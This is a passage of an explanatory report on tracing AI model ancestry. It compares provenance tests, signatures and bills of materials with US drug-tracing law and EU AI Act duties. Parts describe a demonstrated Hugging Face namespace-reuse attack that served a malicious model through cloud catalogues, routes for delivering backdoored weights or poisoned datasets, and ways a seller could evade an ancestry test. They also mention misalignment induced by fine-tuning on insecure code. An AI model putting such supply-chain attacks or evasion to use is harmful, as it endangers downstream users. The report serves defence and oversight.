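Many hosted models do not provide probabilities. Alice can estimate them by giving Bob's model the first 16 tokens of a passage, letting it write one more, and checking whether that token matches the original. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this with 3 million passages on an unmodified OLMo model. The p-value was 0.00016 with one reply per passage and about 6 × 10⁻⁷ with four.

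They estimated that testing a hosted model whose interface does reveal probabilities would cost about $180, at May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini. The test is cheap, but it involves 56 million very short requests, which Bob might notice or block.

If Alice cannot query Bob's model, she may still have text it generated, such as posts from a social media account. In one method, she searches the text for short strings that also appear in her training data, then checks whether the matches come more often from later training batches. This method needs a lot of text. The median p-value was 0.025 with 1.28 million tokens from an unmodified Pythia model, and about 0.0003 with 19.2 million.

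A more sensitive method needs only a few hundred tokens. Alice repeats the last part of training several times from a saved checkpoint, with the data in a different order each time. If Bob's text is much more probable under her original model than under these copies, it probably came from her model or a close descendant. For 640 tokens from an OLMo model with 7 billion weights, the median p-value was 0.0014, but a quarter of the trials gave values above 0.06. In experiments with tiny models, the method stopped working once Bob had fine-tuned on 1% as many documents as Alice used in training.

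All these methods require Alice's training data in its original order, so a buyer or regulator cannot use them without her help. Companies may not want to disclose the data, for copyright or competitive reasons. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could release part of the order, such as the sequence of its Wikipedia articles, so that others can check the result.

A regulator should also ask for proof that the training order is genuine. A dishonest Alice could query Bob's model first, sort some passages by the probabilities it gave them, and present the result as her training order. Dated training logs would make this much harder.

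### Shared mistakes on multiple-choice questions

Stemma looks for unusual wrong answers that two models share, much as a teacher might suspect copying when two pupils make the same odd mistakes. It does not need anyone's training data.

The tester starts with 3,000 questions from MMLU, a public test of general knowledge, and asks the possible parent each question four times, with the four options in a different order each time. Stemma keeps the questions on which the parent prefers the same wrong answer in most of the orders and an unrelated model usually answers differently. It then ranks them by how strongly the parent prefers its answer and how rarely the unrelated model agrees. The suspect answers the 40 top-ranked questions in all four orders, and its score is the share of those 160 answers that match the parent's.

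In one example, an instruction-tuned descendant of Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as its parent on 39 of 40 selected questions, while a model from another Qwen generation matched that parent on only 10.

Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on 770 pairs of models, 98 of them related. It scored a randomly chosen related pair higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair 96.7% of the time (an AUC of 0.967). At a threshold that wrongly flagged no more than 1% of unrelated pairs, it detected 86 of the 98 related pairs (87.8%). It still worked when they changed the system prompt, added retrieved documents or altered how randomly the model chose its words.

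Stemma needs the possible parent's scores for each answer option, so it works best when that model is open. The suspect must also be able to answer multiple-choice questions reliably. Zhang and colleagues assumed the seller was not trying to evade the test, but the questions are public, so a seller could train a model to answer them differently.

Results like these depend heavily on the test conditions. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reported high detection rates and almost no false matches for its own method across about 700 modified models. When Zhang and colleagues ran that method with reduced settings to save computing time, it did little better than chance.

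Prompt format can matter as much. The older next-token test had an AUC of only 0.556 in the main comparison, where many parents received plain text and the suspects received the same text inside a chat template. When every model received plain text, its AUC rose to 0.988, slightly above Stemma's 0.965. A tester who doesn't know what text a product adds to each question could therefore miss a real relative.

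### Finding the family but not the parent

TokenPrint, from Wu and colleagues, gives every model the same 250 unfinished statements, such as "The capital of Burkina Faso is". It lists each model's 20 most likely next tokens, then divides the number of tokens that two models' lists share by the number of different tokens across both. Two lists with 10 tokens in common would score 10 ÷ 30, or 0.33.

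The standard version reads these tokens from a layer near the end of the model, which requires access to the weights. But Wu and colleagues found that the model's final outputs separated families better, with an AUC of 0.90 compared with 0.86. Using only the five most likely output tokens gave an AUC of 0.87, so the method could work on a hosted model that reveals a few likely tokens.

They also tried to identify the parents of five models that DeepSeek had made by training Qwen and Llama models on answers from its own R1 model. TokenPrint ranked 33 candidates for each one. These rankings used the standard version of TokenPrint, so a buyer without the weights might get different results.

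| DeepSeek model | Closest candidate | True base |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3-0.6B (0.27) | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (0.26) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (0.31) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (0.31) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (0.47) | Qwen2.5-14B (0.46) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (0.58) | Qwen2.5-32B (0.57) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (0.32) | Llama-3.1-8B (0.29) |

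The true base ranked first in one case and second in the other four, where a close relative scored slightly higher. TokenPrint is therefore good at narrowing the search to a family, but often cannot identify the parent. Some model always ranks first, even if the true parent is not among the candidates. When Wu and colleagues removed the true parent, the closest remaining model still came from the same developers' model family in all five cases.

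Models trained on similar data can also look related. After correcting for tokens that are common in any answer, Wu and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.35 between independent models trained on identical data, compared with 0.33 between fine-tuned models and their parents and 0.17 between models with no known relationship. Shared data raised similarity even between models from different organisations. A high score may therefore mean that two developers used the same dataset, which is useful to know but is not evidence of copied weights.

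### Models with several ancestors

Qiu and colleagues' method, Model Provenance Sets, returns a list of likely ancestors instead of a single name, because a model can have several.

It gives the product and every candidate up to 100,000 unfinished sentences and measures how much each candidate's next word differs from the product's. For each candidate i, it then calculates

tᵢ = (candidate's average distance − average distance of all candidates) ÷ standard error.

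The candidate with the lowest value is the closest to the product. To check whether it stands out, the method repeatedly shuffles which candidate gets which distance for each sentence and recalculates the lowest value. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a value that low, the method moves the candidate to the list of likely ancestors and repeats the process with the rest. It stops when no remaining candidate stands out.

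In tests with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the list included both 96% of the time and averaged 2.1 names. However, Qiu and colleagues excluded models with more than 3 billion weights. They found that the signal was weaker for grandparents than for parents, and that models from the parent's family that were not ancestors could be mistaken for the parent.

Given enough sentences, the method is mathematically guaranteed to produce a list that includes every true ancestor at least 95% of the time. But the proof treats the true ancestors as the candidates closest to the product, and TokenPrint's rankings, which measure similarity differently, show that a sibling can be closer than a parent. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many unrelated models could appear on the list.

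These methods make different demands on a tester:

| Method | Needed from each possible parent | Needed from the product |
|---|---|---|
| Training-order test | Training data in its original order | Token probabilities, or millions of short replies |
| Stemma | Scores for each answer option | 160 multiple-choice answers, after a short calibration |
| TokenPrint, output version | Likely next tokens for 250 prompts | Likely next tokens for the same prompts |
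| Model Provenance Sets | Next words for up to 100,000 prompts | Next words for the same prompts |

### Screening 1,000 possible parents

Suppose a regulator compares a product with 1,000 possible parents, one of which is the true parent. Even a test with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly match about ten of the other 999.

If the true parent is among the candidates and the test detects it 87.8% of the time, as Stemma did at this threshold, the regulator should expect about 11 matches, of which at most one is correct. Any particular match has only about an 8% chance of being the true parent (0.878 ÷ 10.87). If the parent is not among the candidates, every match is false.

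A stricter threshold would help, but to expect only 0.05 false matches from 1,000 candidates, the regulator would need a false-positive rate of 0.005%. Zhang and colleagues tested 672 unrelated pairs, far too few to show that a method is that reliable. Most of the p-values from the training-order test would be low enough, but to run that test the regulator would need the training order of every candidate.

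A second test with a 1% error rate would reduce the ten false matches to an average of 0.1, but only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes. Models from the same family, or with similar training data, could easily produce false matches on both. Qiu and colleagues found that methods that judged candidates one at a time returned more wrong names as the pool grew, so they designed theirs to compare all the candidates together.

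The same test is much more informative when other evidence already points to one candidate. Suppose a copyright notice or a leaked name makes it 50% likely that a particular model is the parent. A match at the same threshold would raise that probability to about 99% (0.878 ÷ 0.888). Zhang and colleagues advise against basing an accusation on Stemma's score alone, and recommend checking it against documentation and development records.

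### Why distillation is harder to detect

These tests are mostly evidence about inherited weights. They are much weaker at finding a teacher that passed on only its answers.

Some published results can give a different impression because the researchers included distilled models. For example, Stemma's benchmark includes a version of Mistral trained on a DeepSeek model's answers. Zhang and colleagues count it as related to other Mistral models because it has Mistral's weights. Detecting that relationship does not show that Stemma could have found the DeepSeek teacher. Similarly, TokenPrint's rankings of the five R1 models were about their Qwen and Llama bases.

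In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues looked for a teacher. They treated DeepSeek-V3 as the teacher, sampled its answers through its hosted service, and compared its most common first token for each prompt with those of 13 smaller models. Two of the R1-distilled models agreed with it on 85% of prompts, but Qwen3-14B, which was not one of the distilled models, agreed on 86%. As a group, the distilled models did not agree with DeepSeek-V3 clearly more often than the others did (p = 0.13).

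Knowing the base model made the comparison more useful. The distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B agreed with DeepSeek-V3 on 79% of prompts, compared with 69% for an ordinary instruction-tuned version. Distillation may have moved the model's answers towards the teacher's, but this is only one pair, and the two versions' training differed in other ways.

The training-order test does not yet fill this gap, because Kuditipudi and colleagues tested models that had inherited weights, not new models trained only on the answers of Alice's model. We therefore don't know whether such a model would also pick up traces of her training order. A model could test negative on any of these tests and still have many ancestors through its training data.

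### From a relative to a defect

A match does not show that the product inherited a particular defect. Further training may have weakened the defect or introduced a different one, and the matching model may be a sibling that never had the original defect.

Still, a match can help a customer who cannot run Microsoft's backdoor scanner on a rented product. If the product's closest relative is an open model, the customer can download and scan that model instead. The customer can then easily try any trigger the scan finds on the product itself, without first proving exactly how the two models are related.

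## Tracing records and the laws that require them

Ancestry tests are meant to recover information that a supplier could have written down and passed on. Since 2015, the Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 has required US companies to pass on sales records for most prescription medicines. AI models have no equivalent, although the EU requires some disclosure and some developers sign their model files or list the models' components.

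### From the pharmacy back to the manufacturer

Under the act's definitions in the U.S. Code, each package carries a barcode that records its product code, a serial number of up to 20 characters, a lot number and an expiry date. The product code and serial number together are unique to each package, so investigators can tell apart two bottles from the same lot.

Whenever the package changes owner, the seller sends the buyer these details, along with the medicine's name and strength, the date, and both companies' names and addresses. The seller also declares that it is properly licensed or registered, as was the company it bought from, and that it did not knowingly ship a suspect product or give false information. A trader who didn't know the contents were fake could honestly sign this declaration, so it is better evidence of who sold the package than of what is in it.

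Suppose a pharmacist thinks a bottle looks wrong, sets it aside, and asks the manufacturer whether the serial number is genuine. Under the U.S. Code, the manufacturer has 24 hours to answer. If the number doesn't match, the manufacturer must investigate. If it concludes that the product is illegitimate, it has another 24 hours to warn the FDA and any direct trading partners that may have received the product.

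A matching number is weaker evidence, because a counterfeiter can copy one from a real package, much as somebody put genuine batch numbers on the false drums in Pakistan. FDA's *Enhanced Drug Distribution Security at the Package Level* (2024) tells companies to treat two packages with the same serial number as suspect, but this catches a copy only if somebody notices that they share a number.

An investigator traces the bottle back one sale at a time. The pharmacy's record shows which wholesaler sold it the bottle, the wholesaler's record shows which company it bought from, and so on back to the manufacturer. Until November 2023, each seller had to pass on the history of all earlier sales. Now each company must instead be able to produce its own part of that history on request. The FDA recommends against keeping all the records in one central database, so that each company keeps control of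 its own data.

Manufacturers and wholesalers have about a day to answer an official's request, and pharmacies have two working days. If the bottle passed through two wholesalers, officials could need five working days to question all four owners in turn, even if everyone met the deadline. That is still much faster than the FDA's 18-month effort to enter the factory suspected of supplying Haiti's glycerine.

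The US health department's inspector general tested an earlier version of the system, which recorded lots rather than individual packages. *OIG Finds Most Drugs can be Traced Through Supply Chain* (Brennan, 2020) reported that investigators traced all but seven of 44 drugs back to the manufacturer. But HHS OIG (2020) found that the records showed who had owned a drug but not where it had physically been. A warehouse company that stores medicines without buying them, for example, does not appear as an owner. The inspector general recommended that the FDA ask Congress for the power to require a complete physical history, and the agency agreed.

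### Enforcement in late 2026

Electronic tracing of individual packages was due to begin on 27 November 2023, but the FDA gave companies another year to get their systems working. Later deadlines passed for manufacturers in May 2025, wholesalers in August and larger pharmacies in November, according to Hogan Lovells' *DSCSA supply chain rules in 2026, and how upstream partners can de-risk*.

Small pharmacies still have until 27 November 2027 to meet some of the requirements. FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* defines a small pharmacy as one whose owner has 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and technicians. The agency is using the time to assess whether these pharmacies can obtain and afford the technology. ArentFox Schiff's *A Refill on Relief* stresses that the exemption does not cover every requirement. Small pharmacies must still deal with authorised sellers, investigate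 suspect products and keep access to sales records, according to NCPA's *Pharmacies speak up on DSCSA* (2026).

The FDA has issued few warning letters under the act. RAPS reported that one sent to Sterling Distributors in June 2025 was the third of its kind to a wholesaler since 2013. Among other things, Sterling had failed to answer officials' requests for information. A single company that doesn't respond can prevent officials from tracing a drug through the supply chain.

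In April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to a medical spa in Texas. According to Sidley's *U.S. FDA Issues First Drug Supply Chain Security Act Warning Letter* (2026), it appears to be the first letter under that law to a business that supplies medicines directly to patients. Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA warns Texas medical spa for Botox dispensing discrepancies*, explains that the spa had dispensed significantly more Botox than it had bought through legitimate channels. Inspectors could discover this by comparing the quantities bought and dispensed, without testing any vials.

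### The records stop at the finished medicine

The act would not have traced any of the contaminated ingredients described earlier to their source, because it covers only finished prescription medicines. A query about Baxter's heparin would have ended at Baxter, several steps short of the workshops and consolidators in China. A query about contaminated valsartan tablets would have ended at the company selling them instead of at Huahai. The act counts the company that holds a medicine's approval as a manufacturer, so a query may not even reach the factory that pressed the tablets. FDA's *Drug Supply Chain Security Act Product Tracing Requirements* also lists over-the-counter drugs among the exclusions, which leaves out many cough syrups.

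The records do not extend to the patient either, because dispensing a medicine on prescription does not count as a transaction. A hospital may be able to show that it bought a contaminated lot but not which patients received it. Missing lot numbers also hampered the FDA's investigation of the heparin deaths.

The act is more useful once somebody has found the source. If a manufacturer's own records show which lots contain a bad ingredient, the sales records can show where those lots went.

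Information about even one more tier of suppliers can greatly change estimates of dependence on a country. Schondelmeyer (2025), in *Designing A Resilient U.S. Drug Supply*, told a congressional commission that China makes 13.0% of the daily doses of generic medicines used in the US, and India makes 47.2%. But Indian manufacturers buy about 70% of their active ingredients from China. Including Indian doses made with Chinese ingredients raises the share that depends on China to about 46% (13.0 + 0.70 × 47.2).

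Schondelmeyer said the US government has no market-wide database of ingredient makers. Individual agencies already hold some of the necessary data, but nobody is responsible for combining it. Even where reporting is required, the data may be incomplete. FDA Law Blog's *Drug Amount Reporting* describes an FDA list from March 2026 of 7,734 companies that appeared not to have filed required reports on how much of each drug they made, although only 1,254 of them had active drug listings. The FDA has also proposed a rule that CPA, which campaigns for US manufacturing, welcomed as a way to expose hidden foreign suppliers. The public could comment on the proposal until 11 September 2026.

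### When a trusted model name leads to a different model

The name a developer uses to download an AI model can later refer to a different model, whereas a drug's serial number stays with one package.

A model's name on Hugging Face includes its owner's account name, which becomes available again if the owner deletes the account. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed how an attacker could exploit this. They found that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry both still offered models in their catalogues whose owners had deleted their Hugging Face accounts.

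For each catalogue, they registered one of the abandoned account names and uploaded a model under the old model's name, with added code that opened a connection to their own computers. When they deployed the model through the catalogue, the cloud service fetched their version, and they gained access to the environment running it. They removed the code after the demonstration. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models whose account names anyone could claim.

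The danger is greater when a model has moved to a new owner. If the owner deletes the account without transferring the model, downloads fail and users know something has changed. After a transfer, Hugging Face redirects the old name to the new one, so downloads keep working. If the old account is then deleted and an attacker registers its name, the attacker's model takes priority over the redirect, and users' unchanged software downloads that model instead.

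The replacement models contained malicious code rather than a learned backdoor. But an attacker could use the same route to deliver backdoored weights, much as a fraudster can refill an empty medicine drum that still has its original label.

Google began scanning its catalogue daily for abandoned models after Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem in February 2025. Saraf and Balassiano advise developers to request a model using the long code that identifies its exact revision. A replacement uploaded by someone else would have a different code, so the request should fail instead of fetching the wrong model. Developers can also scan a model and then keep their own copy.

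### What a signature on a model proves

A cryptographic signature can show who approved a file and whether it has changed since. The developer's software computes a hash for each model file, then signs a list of the hashes with a private key. A hash is a short string that almost certainly changes if anything in the file does. A customer recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for this in April 2025.

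The customer also has to know whose signature to expect. An attacker who took over an abandoned account could sign the replacement model with their own key, and the signature would be valid.

A signature also does not prove anything about how a developer trained the model. A developer who unknowingly built on a backdoored base model could sign the result, and every copy would pass the check. In the Panama case, a signature from the trader Fortune Way would have shown that its certificate was authentic, but the purity figure would still have been false. Signatures could have helped if buyers had insisted on a certificate signed by the original factory, because checking the signature would have revealed whether a trader had replaced the factory's name.

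Fine-tuning and quantisation change a model's files, so the parent's signature no longer matches. The new developer has to sign the new files, and can include the parent's hash in a signed statement. The hash identifies the claimed parent exactly, which a name does not. The statement is only a claim, but anyone with both sets of weights can compare them. Customers who rent a model have to trust the host to check the files.

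Xu and colleagues suggest that sites such as Hugging Face keep a registry of how models descend from one another, so the record does not depend on what each new developer chooses to disclose. They also propose attaching licence terms to the weights themselves. They studied the loss of licence information, but a registry would be at least as useful for warnings about defects. They acknowledge that the technology is at an early stage.

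### A bill of materials for SmolLM3

When a flaw is discovered in a software library, companies can find which of their products contain that library by checking each product's bill of materials, a list of its components. An AI bill of materials adds parent models, datasets, training methods and test results. Two widely used formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, have fields for this kind of information.

A short version for the base model of SmolLM3, whose link to Llama 3 took three model and dataset cards to trace, might look like this:

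| Field | Entry | What a buyer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Hugging Face | A signature, if there is one, can confirm this |
| File hashes | One for each weight file | The buyer can recompute them |
| Parent weights | None | Mostly the supplier's word. Weight tests can rule out only the candidates someone compares |
| Training data | FineMath and other collections | The buyer can read FineMath, but has the supplier's word that this version went into training |
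| Models that selected data | Llama-3-70B-Instruct, through FineMath's classifier | The supplier's word |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | The buyer can read the terms, but not confirm that every upstream licence allowed them |
| Test scores | Published results | The buyer can run the tests again |

The buyer can check what the model is and what it does now, but has to take most of its history on trust. A subliminally transmitted trait or a poisoned dataset would have entered during that history.

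Blank fields are also ambiguous. An empty field for models that selected data may mean that there were none or that the supplier never asked. A useful form would make suppliers choose between "none" and "unknown".

US government guidance recommends many of these records but doesn't require them. In 2024 NIST, the US standards agency, advised developers of generative AI to track the provenance of a model, its components and its derivatives. In May 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and foreign partner agencies recommended hashes and digital signatures to protect AI data. They also warned that an attacker could buy an expired web address that a training dataset still points to, which is the same weakness as with abandoned Hugging Face accounts, but one tier further up. A buyer can cite the guidance in a contract negotiation but cannot use it to force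 a supplier to disclose anything.

### What the EU requires developers to pass on

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. These providers must give companies that build products on their models enough information to understand what the models can and cannot do. This information must include at least the intended tasks, the architecture and number of weights, the licence, and the type and provenance of the training data. The act also protects trade secrets, which leaves room for argument about how much detail is enough.

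The act's minimum list has no separate entry for parent models, but the documentation form in the EU's voluntary code of practice includes one. Providers must also publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's template, they should name any general-purpose model on the market that they used to generate synthetic training data. If providers fill in the template properly, the summary could reveal some of the teacher models that are hard to find with ancestry tests, but it would probably omit a model that only filtered or scored data.

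Providers of free and open-source models do not have to prepare the documentation for downstream companies, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the act calls systemic risk. They still have to publish the training summary. The exemption is reasonable if the public model card is complete, but many cards do not list a parent model.

A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider itself. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set the threshold at one-third of the compute used to train the original model. Cursor says its additional training of Composer 2 used about three times as much compute as training the base model, or about nine times the threshold. If so, Cursor would be a provider under the guidelines, but its documentation duties would cover only its own modification.

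However, the threshold is a poor guide to risk. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it misaligned, using only a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train the original model. A company could do the same to an open model, sell the result and stay far below the threshold. Other parts of the act may still apply to its product, but the company would not have to give customers the account of the modification that a provider must give.

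The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 would mainly have delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, and would have left these disclosure duties in place.

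Xu and colleagues argue that the EU rules and NIST's risk management framework both implicitly rely on disclosures remaining visible as models pass from one developer to the next. Their data on how licence terms disappear suggests that disclosures do not remain visible. The EU duties might help preserve them for large commercial models, but are less likely to help with the long chains of models on Hugging Face, where most modifications are small and many developers are individuals.

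### Recalling a model

The FDA generally cannot order a company to recall an ordinary prescription medicine, though companies usually agree when it asks. The sales records then show who bought the affected lots, and pharmacies can take the packages off their shelves.

A hosted model is easier to recall than a medicine, because the host can stop running it for everyone at once. A downloaded model is much harder to recall. Its developer or Hugging Face can delete the original files, but not the copies people have already downloaded. Hugging Face counts downloads, but people can download most public models without giving a name, so nobody has a full list of whom to warn.

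Many of those people will also have made new models. A hash would identify exact copies of the original but not fine-tuned or compressed descendants, so each developer has to pass a warning on to the next. If each did so 90% of the time, the warning would arrive only 53% of the time after six steps (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53), the average path length Chen and colleagues found on Hugging Face.

Deleting a model can even make things worse, because it removes a record that users of its descendants need. If the whole account is deleted too, someone else can claim its name. It would be better to remove the weights but keep the page, with the hashes, the reason for withdrawal and a list of known descendants. Hugging Face would also need to reserve the account name permanently.

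Following the advice to keep a private copy or request an exact revision protects a company from a replaced model, but it also cuts the company off from corrections. The company then needs another way to receive warnings, such as a mailing list for each model or a public database that its software checks regularly.

The European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. This probably works against a company that hosts its own model and wants to keep selling in Europe, but it cannot erase weights from computers whose owners the provider doesn't know. The developer may have no right to demand those copies back, because permissive licences such as MIT do not normally include one. In the US, officials would have to rely on more general powers, such as consumer protection law or export controls.

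### The cost of disclosure and the case for secrecy

Small companies worry about cost. The drug tracing act allows the FDA to waive requirements that would cause undue economic hardship. A pharmacy can also pay a wholesaler or another company to keep its records, though it remains legally responsible for them. AI developers could reduce their costs by having training software automatically record the parent model's hash and the datasets. Reconstructing the history of existing models would be harder, so any requirement should probably start with new ones.

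Mapping a whole industry need not be expensive. Schondelmeyer estimates that maintaining the two existing private maps of the US drug supply costs about $15 million to $20 million a year. Even the higher figure is about 0.003% of the $639.2 billion the US spent on medicines in 2024. The estimate excludes what companies would spend on collecting and reporting their own data, which could be much more.

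Companies also have commercial reasons to keep suppliers secret. The traders in the Panama case risked losing their customers if they revealed the factory's name, and an AI company may not want competitors to know which models or data it found useful. But New Zealand's government publishes the names and locations of the companies that make each medicine and its active ingredient. Schondelmeyer says this does not appear to have harmed manufacturers, many of which sell the same products in the US. Naming a supplier also reveals less than publishing a process or a dataset.

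Where secrecy is justified, companies can keep records private until someone needs them. Under the drug tracing act, each company holds its own data and produces it for an investigation or recall. An AI developer could similarly publish a hash of its training records and show the records only to an investigator. The hash would prove that nobody had altered the records since publication, but not that they were accurate.

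Security is a more complicated concern. An attacker who knows that a product descends from an open model can look for weaknesses in that model and try them on the product. But the product's owner and customers can use the same information to look for those weaknesses first. Secrecy is also unreliable protection, because a stray internal label can reveal the ancestor, as one did with Composer 2.

Some developers have a stronger motive for silence. A company that trained on a competitor's outputs in breach of the competitor's terms could invite a lawsuit by disclosing it. Confidential reporting to a regulator would help only partly, because a court might later order the company to hand over the same records. Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to leave an ancestor out of the record by limiting how litigants use safety disclosures, but this would also protect companies that broke the rules.
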